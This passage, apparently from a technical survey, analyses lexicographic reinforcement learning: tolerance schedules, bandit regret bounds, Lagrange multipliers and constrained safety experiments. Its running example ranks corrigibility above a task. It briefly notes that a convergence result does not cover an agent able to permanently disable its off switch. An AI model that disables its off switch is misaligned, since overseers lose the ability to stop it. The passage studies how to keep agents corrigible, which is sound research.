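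Skalse and colleagues call their condition "quite strong". In their experiments, they set the tolerance in proportion to the values, so the designer doesn't have to change it when the rewards are rescaled. A tolerance of 1 percent, for example, would be 1 for an action worth 100 and 0.01 for an action worth 1. But if the objective counts violations and the best possible value is 0, a proportional tolerance shrinks to zero near that value, where the agent needs it.

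### A tolerance that shrinks during training

A designer who doesn't know the gap can reduce the tolerance towards zero during training, so that it eventually falls below any gap. Skalse and colleagues explain in their supplement that this can fail if the tolerance shrinks faster than the estimates converge. The agent then stops recognizing ties, and noise in its estimates of the higher objective decides between actions that should be compared on the lower one.

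The rates matter even in a one-step problem. Suppose the agent averages $n$ noisy rewards for each of two tied actions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two schedules for the tolerance:

| Trials of each action ($n$) | Ties recognized with $\tau = 1/n$ | Ties recognized with $\tau = 1/n^{1/4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06% | Over 99.9% |

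The errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The faster schedule shrinks the tolerance more quickly than that, so the agent gets worse at recognizing ties even as its estimates improve. The slower schedule avoids this problem here, but its tolerance doesn't fall below 0.01 until each action has been tried 100 million times. Until then, the agent can treat B as equal to A and D and choose it for its higher task value.

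With delayed rewards, even the slower schedule can shrink the tolerance too fast. For example, if a state has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, its true value is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. If the estimate starts at 0 and the learning rate is $1/n$, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.01}$, and after a million updates the estimate has reached only about 13. If the agent in another state can either move to this one or take an immediate reward of 99, both options have a true value of 99. But after a million updates the agent's estimates for them still differ by more than 80, while the slower schedule has reduced the tolerance to 0.03.

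A learning rate of $1/n^{0.6}$, which also satisfies the theorem's fourth condition, solves the problem in this case. The error after a million updates is about 0.2, still above 0.03, but it goes on to shrink faster than the tolerance does. Theorem 1 guarantees that the estimates converge but doesn't specify how fast, so a designer can't use it to determine which schedule is slow enough.

### A guarantee for any tolerance

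Proposition 1 drops the condition on the gap. For any tolerance above zero, if the other four conditions hold, the first two objectives end up close to their values under a lexicographically optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$J_i(\pi^*) - J_i(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma} + (\text{a term that shrinks to zero}), \qquad i = 1, 2$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the agent's policy at time $t$. With a tolerance of 0.005 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is 5, which guarantees nothing if the objective is a probability. But if the tolerance is below the gap, Theorem 1 applies and the final loss is zero.

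The agent gives up at most $\tau$ on the top objective at each step, so the bound on that objective follows from the geometric series used for slack per action. For the second objective, a tolerance that is too large lets extra actions through the first filter but never removes any of the best ones. The best achievable value on the second objective is therefore at least as high as under $\pi^*$, and the agent again gives up at most $\tau$ per step in the second filter. It can do better than $\pi^*$ on the second objective by giving up some value on the first.

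An example with one state shows that the bound is tight for both objectives. Let the tolerance be 0.01 and the discount factor 0.99. One action gives rewards of (0.01, 0.01, 0) on three objectives, and the other gives (0, 0, 1). Always taking the first action gives a discounted total of 1 on each of the top two objectives. But the second action is only 0.01 worse on each, so it passes both filters and is chosen because it is better on the third objective. The agent takes it at every step and gets 0 on both top objectives, a loss of exactly $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$ on each.

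The argument breaks down at the third objective. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, again with a tolerance of 0.01:

| Action | Values | First filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1.000, 0.50, 100) | Kept | Removed |
| Q | (0.995, 0.60, 0) | Kept | Chosen |

P is lexicographically optimal because it is best on the top objective. Q is within the tolerance there, so it passes the first filter. The second filter then removes P, which scores 0.10 below Q's 0.60 on the second objective. Choosing Q over P loses only 0.005 on the top objective and gains 0.10 on the second, so the proposition holds. The third objective falls from 100 to 0, and Q would still be selected if P scored a million on it. Miura and colleagues' observation that more slack can hurt an objective further down the list has the same cause.

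The proposition covers both objectives of an agent that ranks one corrigibility objective above one task objective. If the designer splits corrigibility into several ranked objectives, the proposition covers only the top two.

Skalse and colleagues also state the proposition for SARSA, but a small counterexample shows that SARSA can violate the bound on the second objective. Let the tolerance be 0.01 and the discount factor 0.99. At the start, going right ends the episode with no reward. Going left gives a reward of 10 on the second objective and leads to two further choices. At each one, the agent can trade 0.009 of the first objective for 0.02 of the second, or refuse. The lexicographically optimal policy goes left and refuses both trades, for a value of 0 on the first objective and 10 on the second.

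Each trade is within the tolerance, so the agent learns to accept both. SARSA subtracts these later losses, about 0.018 in total, from the value of going left. Going left is then outside the tolerance at the start, so the agent goes right and ends up 10 below the optimum on the second objective, although the bound allows a loss of only 1. Lexicographic Q-learning instead calculates the top objective's values as if the agent will refuse the trades, so the agent goes left, accepts both trades and stays within the bound.

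### Learning time with more objectives

Extra objectives don't require separate experience, since each step updates every table. Skalse and colleagues timed their algorithms as they added reward functions and found that learning time grew sublinearly with the number of rewards. They conclude that the methods can handle many objectives. Some slowdown is unavoidable, because the agent has another table to update at each step and a lower objective can't settle until the filters above it have. The experiment measured speed, not how far the third objective can fall when the tolerance is too large.

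### Regret and the trade-off parameter

Theorems 1 and 2 describe what happens after unlimited training. Guarantees for a limited number of steps exist mainly for bandits, which are one-step decision problems that the agent faces repeatedly. Each option is called an arm, after the lever of a slot machine, and has a fixed but unknown average reward $\mu_i(a)$ on each objective. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the lexicographically optimal arm $a^*$. After $T$ rounds, the regret on objective $i$ is

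$$R_i(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mu_i(a^*) - \mu_i(a_t)\big)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Regret on a lower-priority objective can be negative. For example, if only A, B and C are available, an agent that picks C ten times has a regret of 5 on corrigibility and −1,000 on the task.

*Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (Hüyük and Tekin, 2019) describes a sharp form of the problem of ties, called the identifiability problem. Suppose two arms have the same average reward on the first objective, and one is better on the second. The agent can become almost certain which arm is better on the second objective, but never that this arm is lexicographically optimal, because no finite amount of data rules out a tiny difference between the arms on the first.

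The difficulty disappears if the agent knows the optimal arm's average reward on every objective, because it can then check each arm against those numbers. Hüyük and Tekin's algorithm keeps an arm as a candidate if its observed average on each objective is within $\sqrt{4 \log n / n}$ of the known optimum, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried the arm. This margin is about 0.43 after 100 trials and 0.06 after 10,000. It shrinks slightly more slowly than the errors do, as a tolerance should. The expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the agent runs. The same holds if the agent instead knows, for each objective, a threshold between the optimal arm's value and the next-best arm's. Without prior knowledge, their regret bound grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$, because the agent settles for nearly optimal arms.

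Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later improved on this rate in *Lexicographic Lipschitz Bandits* and also allowed infinitely many arms. For problems where rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved an almost optimal bound of about $d\sqrt{T}$ in *Multiple Trade-offs*. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

Much of this work assumes a limit on how much a lower objective can gain from a loss on a higher one. The trade-off parameter $\lambda$ must satisfy, for every arm $a$ and every objective $i$ below the first,

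$$\mu_i(a) - \mu_i(a^*) \;\le\; \lambda \max_{j<i}\big(\mu_j(a^*) - \mu_j(a)\big)$$

Choosing B over A gains 5 on the task and loses 0.01 on corrigibility, while choosing C over A gains 100 and loses 0.5. The ratios are 500 and 200, so $\lambda$ must be at least 500. If C's task value rises to 100,000, $\lambda$ must be at least 200,000. These are the weights above which a weighted sum selected A in the earlier table, so with two objectives, an agent that knows $\lambda$ also knows a sufficient weight. No finite $\lambda$ exists in the earlier example where the agent chooses any $x$ between 0 and 1, because the gain per unit of loss is $1/x$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches 0.

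### Wider margins for lower objectives

An algorithm given $\lambda$ can prevent the collapse of the third objective. Xue gives an example with three actions worth (5, 5, 5), (1, 5, 5) and (4, 10, 1). Early in training, the agent can't yet distinguish 4 from 5, so it keeps the third action. Because that action is worth 10 on the second objective, the agent then eliminates the first action, the optimal one, and is left with a value of 1 on the third objective.

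The remedy is a wider margin at each lower level. Suppose every estimate is within $c$ of its true value, and the first filter has a margin of $2c$. An action that passes may truly be worse than the best by up to $4c$. On the second objective it can therefore beat the optimal action by up to $4\lambda c$, and estimation errors can add another $2c$. A margin of $(2 + 4\lambda)c$ guarantees that the optimal action survives. For objective $i$, the margin becomes

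$$(2 + 4\lambda + \dots + 4\lambda^{i-1})\,c$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 5. When $c$ is 0.5, the first filter has a margin of 1 and keeps the action worth 4. But the second filter has a margin of 11, so it keeps the optimal action even though that action scores 5 less than the best. As $c$ falls further, the first filter removes the inferior action. The margin is wide only while the estimates are poor, and the agent doesn't need the value gap as an input.

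*Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares two elimination algorithms that deal with the identifiability problem differently. LexElim-Out works through the objectives in order, and the designer must tell it how many arms tie for best at each level. It stops filtering when that many arms remain. If the designer says that two arms tie on corrigibility but only A is best, it can stop with A and B and then choose B. If the designer says that one arm is best but A and D tie, it will probably never finish the first level. Xue and colleagues argue that this requires no more knowledge than the usual assumption that a single-objective problem has one best arm. But a designer would rarely know how many actions are exactly as corrigible as the best one.

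LexElim-In instead needs $\lambda$ and uses all the objectives in every round. An arm that is hard to rule out on the first objective may be easy to rule out on the second. Suppose an arm is worse than the optimal one by 0.01 on the first objective and by 0.5 on the second. The number of trials needed to rule it out is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap, which is 10,000 for the first objective alone. If $\lambda$ is 1, the second objective provides an effective gap of $0.5/(1+\lambda) = 0.25$, which reduces the figure to 16. This extra information lets the algorithm beat the proven lower limit for problems with one objective. With a $\lambda$ of 500, however, the effective gap is about 0.001 and the second objective does not help.

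A paper from August 2026 compares lexicographic filtering directly with a weighted sum. In Xue, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, each arm is a matrix, which can represent pairings such as users with products or flights with hotels. The rewards depend on a few hidden factors, and the regret grows with the number of these factors instead of the full size of the matrix. The weighted sum gives objective $i$ of $m$ a weight of $(1+\lambda)^{m-i}$. Both methods have regret that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, but the factors in front differ:

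| Objective, with $m = 3$ and $\lambda = 5$ | Lexicographic filter | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.7 | 43 |
| Second | 10.4 | 43 |
| Third | 53.7 | 43 |

The lexicographic filter's factor is $\sqrt{m}\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1})$. The filter has a large advantage on the top objective, where $\lambda$ has no effect. Xue and colleagues describe its dependence on $\lambda$ as better throughout, but their comparison omits the $\sqrt{m}$. With three objectives, the filter's factor for the last objective is larger once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.4.

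Their experiments used ten arms with exact ties. Three arms were best on the first objective, two of those were also best on the second, and only one of those two was best on the third. Over 10,000 rounds, the weighted-sum method had the lowest regret on the second and third objectives. The lexicographic method took about 4 seconds per run, compared with 228 for the weighted-sum method. It was faster because it updated each estimate with only the latest observation, while the weighted-sum method refitted its estimates to all past data in every round.

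### Finite-time guarantees for full decision processes

For decisions with many steps, Xue's 2025 paper on linear rewards provides what it describes as the first regret guarantee for multi-objective reinforcement learning. It covers problems where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ features. Any problem with finitely many states and actions qualifies if each pair of a state and an action has its own feature. Over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret on objective $i$ is at most about

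$$(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{i-1})\; d\,H^2 \sqrt{N}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

The algorithm bases its tolerance on the uncertainty of its estimates. At each step it checks the uncertainty for each available action, and if one exceeds a threshold, it tries that action. Otherwise, it filters the actions with the widening margins described above, halves the threshold, and checks again. The tolerance therefore shrinks only when the estimates are accurate enough, which avoids the failure of a fixed schedule.

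Even for small problems, the bound is informative only after many episodes. With 20 states and two actions, $d$ is 40. If an episode has ten steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the regret on the top objective can't exceed 10 per episode. Ignoring the omitted factors, the bound improves on that limit only after about 160,000 episodes. For a second objective with a $\lambda$ of 500, it takes about 40 billion episodes. An agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

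The guarantee also depends on a stronger assumption than a finite $\lambda$. The lexicographically optimal action must remain optimal when the agent's future value is replaced by another weighted combination of later rewards, with the same weights for every objective. Xue doesn't specify which weights are allowed. If they can all be zero, the optimal action must also be the best for immediate reward, which would exclude most problems where an action's effect on corrigibility appears only later. Xue leaves open whether similar bounds are possible without the assumption.

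## Policy gradients with Lagrange multipliers, and how priority differs from a constraint

Lexicographic Q-learning applies its tolerance to each action, so small losses on the top objective can add up over a run. Skalse and colleagues' other algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters directly and limits the loss of the policy as a whole. Its convergence theorem covers any number of objectives, but the multipliers that enforce the priorities can grow without limit as the tolerance shrinks, and some of the theorem's assumptions exclude problems that matter for safety.

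### One constrained problem per objective

The algorithm uses an objective function $K_i(\theta)$ for each reward, which measures how well the policy with parameters $\theta$ does on that reward. In the simplest version, $K_i$ is the score $J_i$. The agent maximizes $K_1$, records the value $k_1$ that it reaches, and then solves a constrained problem:

$$\max_{\theta} K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau$$

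Each further objective adds one more constraint of the same kind, so optimizing the third must keep both $K_1$ and $K_2$ within $\tau$ of their recorded values. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore limits the loss in each to 0.01 over the whole run.

The constraint's limit depends on the value the agent has reached, which may not be the best possible. If training stalls at a corrigibility of 0.6 when 1.0 is achievable, the constraint only keeps corrigibility from falling below 0.6.

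A standard way to solve constrained problems is to put a price on violations. The Lagrangian combines the objective and the constraint in one expression:

$$L_2(\theta, \lambda) = K_2(\theta) + \lambda\big(K_1(\theta) - k_1 + \tau\big)$$

The price $\lambda \ge 0$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent adjusts $\theta$ to increase $L_2$ and adjusts the multiplier at a learning rate $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(k_1 - \tau - K_1(\theta))\big)$$

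If the loss on the top objective exceeds $\tau$, the price rises, and otherwise it falls.

While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the Lagrangian is a weighted sum. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximize it by treating the weighted rewards as a single reward. The method is therefore a weighted sum in which the agent tunes the weight by monitoring the top objective, so the designer doesn't have to calculate a sufficient weight in advance.

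Experiments with simulated robots show why it helps to adjust the penalty weight during training. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) trained robots to move forward while keeping their average motor torque below 25 percent. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, a swimming robot averaged 32.8 percent, while a running robot called HalfCheetah averaged 13.9 percent and earned a reward of −0.4. With a weight that adjusted during training, the swimmer averaged 24 percent. HalfCheetah averaged 26.7 percent, slightly over the limit, and earned 1,547.

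Like any weighted sum, this method handles ties without checking whether estimates are equal, as long as the multiplier is not so large that estimation errors on the top objective outweigh real differences on the lower one.

### What a shrinking tolerance does to the multipliers

The method needs a positive tolerance $\tau$ because Slater's condition requires some policy to satisfy the constraint by a positive margin. If $k_1$ is the maximum and $\tau$ is zero, no policy can do so. Skalse and colleagues therefore start with a positive $\tau$ and shrink it towards zero during training so that the agent approaches the strict order.

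A problem with one parameter shows the effect on the multiplier. Suppose the top objective is $-\theta^2$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$, and the second objective is $\theta$ itself. The constrained problem is to maximize $\theta$ subject to $-\theta^2 \ge -\tau$, and its Lagrangian is $\theta + \lambda(\tau - \theta^2)$. Setting the derivative $1 - 2\lambda\theta$ to zero gives $\theta = 1/(2\lambda)$. The agent goes as far as the constraint allows, to $\theta = \sqrt{\tau}$, so

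$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\tau}}$$

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Solution $\theta$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 500 |

The multiplier grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero. When the tolerance is zero, the solution is $\theta = 0$, and no finite multiplier produces it. This is the earlier example in which an agent could choose any $x$ between 0 and 1 and no finite weight reproduced the strict order.

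Large multipliers are hard to learn. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 but the multiplier is only 25, half the correct value. The agent then chooses $\theta = 0.02$ and loses 0.0004 on the top objective, 0.0003 over the limit. If the measured score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 11 million runs to reduce the standard error to 0.0003. Large multipliers also require small steps. In this example, gradient ascent on $\theta$ overshoots by more each time if the step size is above $1/\lambda$, or 0.02 for a multiplier of 50.

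In some problems, the multiplier stays finite as the tolerance shrinks. With actions A, B and C and a tolerance below 0.01, the best randomized policy takes B with probability $\tau/0.01$ and A otherwise. Each unit of corrigibility lost adds 500 to the task value, so the multiplier is 500 however small the tolerance is. The trade-off parameter from the bandit algorithms has the same value. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the policy can represent every randomized choice, the achievable pairs of scores form a polygon, so the multiplier stays finite. It diverges when the task value gained per unit of corrigibility lost grows without limit near the optimum, which can happen with continuous actions.

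*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound that covers both cases. For any policy that meets the constraint with a margin $\xi$, the optimal multiplier is at most that policy's shortfall from the best permitted policy on the lower objective, divided by $\xi$. In the one-parameter example, $\theta = 0$ has a margin of $\tau$ and a shortfall of $\sqrt{\tau}$, so the bound is $1/\sqrt{\tau}$, twice the true multiplier. In the three-action example, A has a margin of $\tau$ and a shortfall of $500\tau$, so the bound is exactly 500.

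### Running all the objectives at once

An agent could solve the constrained problems one after another, but Skalse and colleagues note that this can be slow when many different policies are optimal for a higher objective. Their algorithm instead works on all the objectives from the start, using different learning rates. The critics, which estimate the values of the current policy, learn fastest. The policy responds to the first objective at a rate $\beta^1$ and to the second at a slower rate $\beta^2$, and the multipliers change more slowly than the policy updates they constrain. All the rates fall towards zero, and the slower ones fall faster. The slow processes are therefore almost fixed relative to the fast ones, so in the limit the result is the same as solving the problems in order.

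With two objectives, each update moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$(\beta^1 + \lambda\beta^2)\,\nabla K_1(\theta) + \beta^2\,\nabla K_2(\theta)$$

If $\beta^1$ is 0.01, $\beta^2$ is 0.001 and $\lambda$ is 3, the top objective gets a coefficient of 0.013 and the second gets 0.001. The effective weight on the top objective relative to the second is therefore 13. The ratio of the learning rates contributes 10 and the multiplier contributes 3.

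Because $\beta^2$ falls faster than $\beta^1$, the learning rates' contribution to the weight, $\beta^1/\beta^2$, also grows without limit. If $\beta^1 = t^{-0.6}$ and $\beta^2 = t^{-0.9}$ at step $t$, the ratio is about 63 after a million steps and reaches 500, the weight needed to prefer A to B, after about a billion. Until then, the multiplier has to supply the rest of the weight. In the one-parameter example, a tolerance equal to $\beta^2$ at the millionth step, about 0.000004, requires a total weight of 250. The theorem requires the tolerance to shrink even faster than the slowest of the policy's learning rates.

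The separation is harder to achieve with more objectives. Every learning rate must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, so a rate of the form $t^{-p}$ needs $p$ above 0.5 and at most 1. Two objectives require five distinct rates in this range. If their exponents are evenly spaced, consecutive rates differ by a factor of less than 6 after a million steps. Ten objectives require 21 rates, and the factor falls to about 1.4, so processes that should run at very different speeds run at almost the same speed.

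### What the algorithm converges to

Theorem 3 extends convergence guarantees for a single reward to several ranked rewards. Suppose a policy-gradient algorithm with one reward converges to a local or global optimum, up to some error. Then its lexicographic version converges under the same conditions to a local or global lexicographic optimum, up to some error. The rewards must be bounded, the policy must be a smooth function of its parameters, all the objective functions must have the same form, and the critics must converge when the policy is fixed.

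Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to two common algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) makes an action more likely if the critic judges it better than the policy's average. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does the same but penalizes large changes to the policy. The lexicographic versions are LA2C and LPPO:

| | LA2C (Corollary 1) | LPPO (Corollary 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Local lexicographic optimum | Global lexicographic optimum |
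| States | Finitely many | A closed, bounded set of vectors |
| Critic | Weighted sum of fixed features | Two-layer neural network |
| Notable restriction | Every state is reachable from every other under every policy | Experience must be spread smoothly over states and actions |

A local optimum is a much weaker guarantee than a global one. If the top objective has peaks at 0.6 and 1.0, LA2C may converge to the peak at 0.6 and then improve task performance from there.

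Because of the reachability condition, Corollary 1 does not cover problems where the agent can permanently disable its off switch, unless training includes resets that restore the switch.

LPPO's global guarantee has its own restrictions. The error disappears only as the networks become infinitely wide, and the penalty on policy changes must have a coefficient above 1. The smoothness condition implies that no state-action pair can have positive probability, so it rules out every problem with finitely many states and actions, including a grid world in Skalse and colleagues' own experiments.

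Theorem 3's error also depends on how closely the policy's parameters can represent any given policy. To calculate this error, Skalse and colleagues tighten each constraint by $\xi = \epsilon_\theta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the representation error and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. If $\epsilon_\theta$ is 0.001, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, then $\xi$ is 0.1. When $k_1$ is the global maximum and the tolerance falls below 0.1, no policy can meet the tightened constraint, and the multiplier in the formula becomes infinite. If the tolerance shrinks to zero, the bound is useful only when $\epsilon_\theta$ is zero, which Skalse and colleagues say is true for policies stored in tables and for sufficiently large neural networks.

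### Two steps in the proof

The proof relies on invexity. A function is invex if all its stationary points, where the gradient is zero, are global optima. Skalse and colleagues reason that if gradient ascent reliably maximizes $K_1$, then $K_1$ must be invex. They conclude that the other objectives, which have the same form, are also invex, and so is their weighted sum, the Lagrangian.

However, a sum of invex functions need not be invex. Nishioka (2025), in *Revisiting Invex Functions*, gives the example of $x - y^2$ and $-x$. Neither function has a stationary point, so both are invex. Their sum, $-y^2$, is stationary wherever $y = 0$, but these points are maxima, so the sum is not invex. The sum is invex if both functions satisfy the definition with the same auxiliary function, called a kernel, but Skalse and colleagues do not show that their objectives share one.

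We can often repair the argument because a weighted sum of rewards is itself a reward. If the original algorithm converges for every bounded reward, it also converges for the Lagrangian with fixed multipliers, and the proof doesn't need to add invex functions. This repair requires all the objectives to have the same discount factor, whereas the theorem allows different ones.

The right multipliers may also fail to identify the right policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, and has a base, R0. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. The best policy chooses at random between the two available actions, which divides the agent's time equally among the three places.

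Suppose each visit to the base earns 1 and each visit to a region earns $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent returns to base on every other step and spends only half its time in the two regions combined. If $\lambda$ is above 1, it stays in one region forever. If $\lambda$ equals 1, every policy earns the same, including the best policy and many that violate the requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that methods based on multipliers do not generally converge to an optimal policy, but they prove that an agent will meet the requirements on average over time if it keeps updating the multipliers while it acts.

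The same thing can happen with actions A and B. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the policy adjusts fully to every change in the multiplier. When the multiplier is above 500, the agent always takes A, and the multiplier falls by $0.001\eta$ per update. When it is below 500, the agent always takes B, and the multiplier rises by $0.009\eta$ per update. The agent takes B during about one update in ten, which is correct on average, but a designer who stops training during one of those updates gets an agent that always takes B. Shrinking the tolerance helps, because the share of updates with B falls towards zero.

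Ding and colleagues prove a finite-time guarantee for a related method with one fixed constraint and a policy stored in a table. Averaged over all the policies during training, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates with exact gradients. Reducing them to a tenth takes 100 times as many updates. The guarantee does not cover the final policy.

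### Priority and constraint

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the same multipliers, but the designer sets the limit in advance. With a priority, the designer asks for the best attainable value, and the algorithm sets the limit from what it achieves. The table compares a constraint, a threshold and a strict priority on corrigibility, for an agent that picks a single action. Action E has values (1.00, 4.9) and action F has (0.60, 10):

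| Available actions | Constraint of at least 0.95 | Threshold of 0.95 | Strict priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B | A |
| A, B, C, E | B | B | E |
| C, F | No solution | F | F |

In the second row, the constrained agent gives up 0.01 of corrigibility to gain 0.1 on the task, because corrigibility above the limit has no value to it. In the third row, no action meets the limit, so the constrained problem has no solution. An agent with a threshold or a priority still prefers the more corrigible action.

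When a constrained problem has no solution, what an algorithm does depends on its design. With only C and F available, corrigibility is at least 0.35 below the limit, so the multiplier keeps rising. Once it exceeds 900, the agent prefers F, which is 0.1 better on corrigibility and 90 worse on the task. But Tessler and colleagues cap the multiplier in the general case, and with a cap of 100 the agent would choose C. Their proof that the method reaches a policy within the limit assumes that every local minimum of the cost is within the limit.

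The difference grows when there are several constraints. Qiu and colleagues note that when unordered constraints conflict, the problem has no solution and nothing in it determines which constraint to relax. Ranking the constraints determines this. A lexicographic algorithm also cannot set an impossible limit, because the policy it has already found satisfies that limit.

A priority therefore suits a designer who doesn't know how safe an agent can be. But some designers have a fixed requirement, such as a legal limit on emissions, and see no benefit in doing better. A constraint expresses that directly, while a strict priority could make the agent sacrifice the whole task for a negligible reduction in emissions.

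### Thresholds as a sequence of constrained problems

A thresholded order combines priority with constraints, and Tercan and Prabhu show how to solve it with algorithms for constrained problems. If some policy can meet all the thresholds, their order doesn't matter, and the agent can treat them as constraints while it maximizes the last objective. If no policy can, the agent has to find the largest $k$ such that some policy meets the top $k$ thresholds.

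Suppose a car has thresholds for collisions, lane departures and travel time, in that order, with passenger comfort last. The agent first checks whether it can meet the collision threshold, then the collision and lane-departure thresholds together, and then all three. If only the last check fails, $k$ is 2. The agent then makes travel time as short as the first two thresholds allow and uses comfort only to break ties.

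This search solves up to one constrained problem per threshold. A binary search needs fewer, because if the top five thresholds are incompatible, so are the top six. With 15 thresholds, four checks are enough. Each check still has to distinguish impossible thresholds from ones the agent is slow to meet.

The policy-gradient algorithm of Skalse and colleagues does not use thresholds. It always protects the achieved value of a higher objective, even if the designer would be satisfied with less.

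### Three safety experiments

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods in simulated environments, running each algorithm ten times in each environment. Their lexicographic agents, LA2C, LPPO and LDQN (a version of lexicographic Q-learning with a neural network), minimized a safety cost first and maximized reward second.

The constrained methods were:

- RCPO, the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, which maximizes reward while keeping the expected cost below a limit.
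- AproPO, from Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, which looks for a random mixture of policies whose expected reward and cost fall within a target range. If no mixture does, it gets as close as it can.
- VaR_AC, an actor-critic algorithm by Chow and colleagues, which limits the probability that the cost exceeds a fixed amount.

In CartSafe, the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. RCPO had a cost limit of 10, AproPO had to keep the cost between 0 and 10 and the reward between 90 and 350, and VaR_AC had to keep the cost under 10 with a probability of at least 0.95. All the algorithms except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost. RCPO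 and AproPO came next, followed by LA2C and LPPO, which reduced the cost more aggressively.

LA2C and LPPO fell short on the second objective. They earned low rewards, although Skalse and colleagues note that the environment allows policies that earn a high reward without ever leaving the safe region. LDQN instead fell short on safety, because it sometimes left the region.

In additional CartSafe tests, LA2C and LPPO reached similar costs whether they optimized the objectives together or one after another. In another test, LDQN's performance changed fairly gradually as its tolerance varied from 0 to 1.

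GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares. The agent earns reward for reaching the goal quickly and incurs a cost for entering an unsafe square. At each step, there is a 0.1 chance that it moves in a random direction. LDQN was the safest agent, but it earned no reward because it mostly stayed near the start. LA2C, LPPO, RCPO and VaR_AC were about equally safe. Of these, LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward, VaR_AC earned a fairly high reward and RCPO earned a low one. AproPO did badly on both safety and reward.

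LDQN may have done what the strict order requires. If every route to the goal passes near unsafe squares, the random moves make any trip risky, while staying near the start is safe. By the lexicographic standard, a policy with a lower cost is better even if it earns no reward, so LDQN ranks above LA2C and LPPO here. Most designers would probably prefer the other two, for the same reason that many would prefer action B to action A.

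In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a cost of 1 for each collision. No algorithm learned to collide noticeably less often than a random agent. Their rewards still rose, and LA2C and RCPO earned about as much reward as ordinary algorithms that ignored the cost. RCPO's limit was a cost of 1, which permits one crash per run, so its result is weak evidence of how constrained methods cope with a demanding limit.

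The lexicographic result follows from how the algorithm sets its limits. If the agent makes no progress on collisions, $k_1$ stays near the level of random driving. The constraint then only prevents the agent from doing worse than that, so the agent is free to pursue the reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but that would be harder to defend if the top objective were corrigibility.

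The experiments test the algorithms under conditions that the theorems mostly don't cover. LPPO's guarantee requires very wide networks with a specific structure, but the networks in the experiments had two hidden layers of 24 neurons each in CartSafe, two of 512 each in Intersection, and no hidden layers in GridNav. The agents also used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's steps, instead of the plain gradient steps in the proof. Skalse and colleagues conclude that their algorithms generally compare well with the constrained methods, but LPPO did worse in a later navigation test by Qiu and colleagues.

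### Safety during training

None of these guarantees applies while the agent is learning. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a policy that is safe in the limit but may be unsafe before then. The method depends on violations, because a multiplier rises only after the agent's measured score has fallen below the threshold. In the one-parameter example, an agent with a multiplier of 1 chooses $\theta = 0.5$ and loses 0.25 on the top objective, which is 2,500 times the tolerance of 0.0001. The multiplier must rise to 50 before the loss is within the tolerance.

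Other methods try to keep the agent safe during training. Miryoosefi and colleagues cite one, constrained policy optimization (Achiam and colleagues, 2017), which aims to satisfy its constraints approximately throughout. But it also needs the designer to set the limits in advance. A designer who wants the strict order has to prevent harm during training in some other way, such as by using a simulator.

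## Policy gradients by projection

Before each update, projection methods remove the part of a lower objective's gradient that would harm a higher one. They need no learned multiplier, unlike the Lagrangian method, which makes corrections only after a loss on the top objective. But projection relies on a linear approximation of each objective around the current policy, and it gives little protection near the top objective's maximum.

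### Removing the harmful part of a gradient

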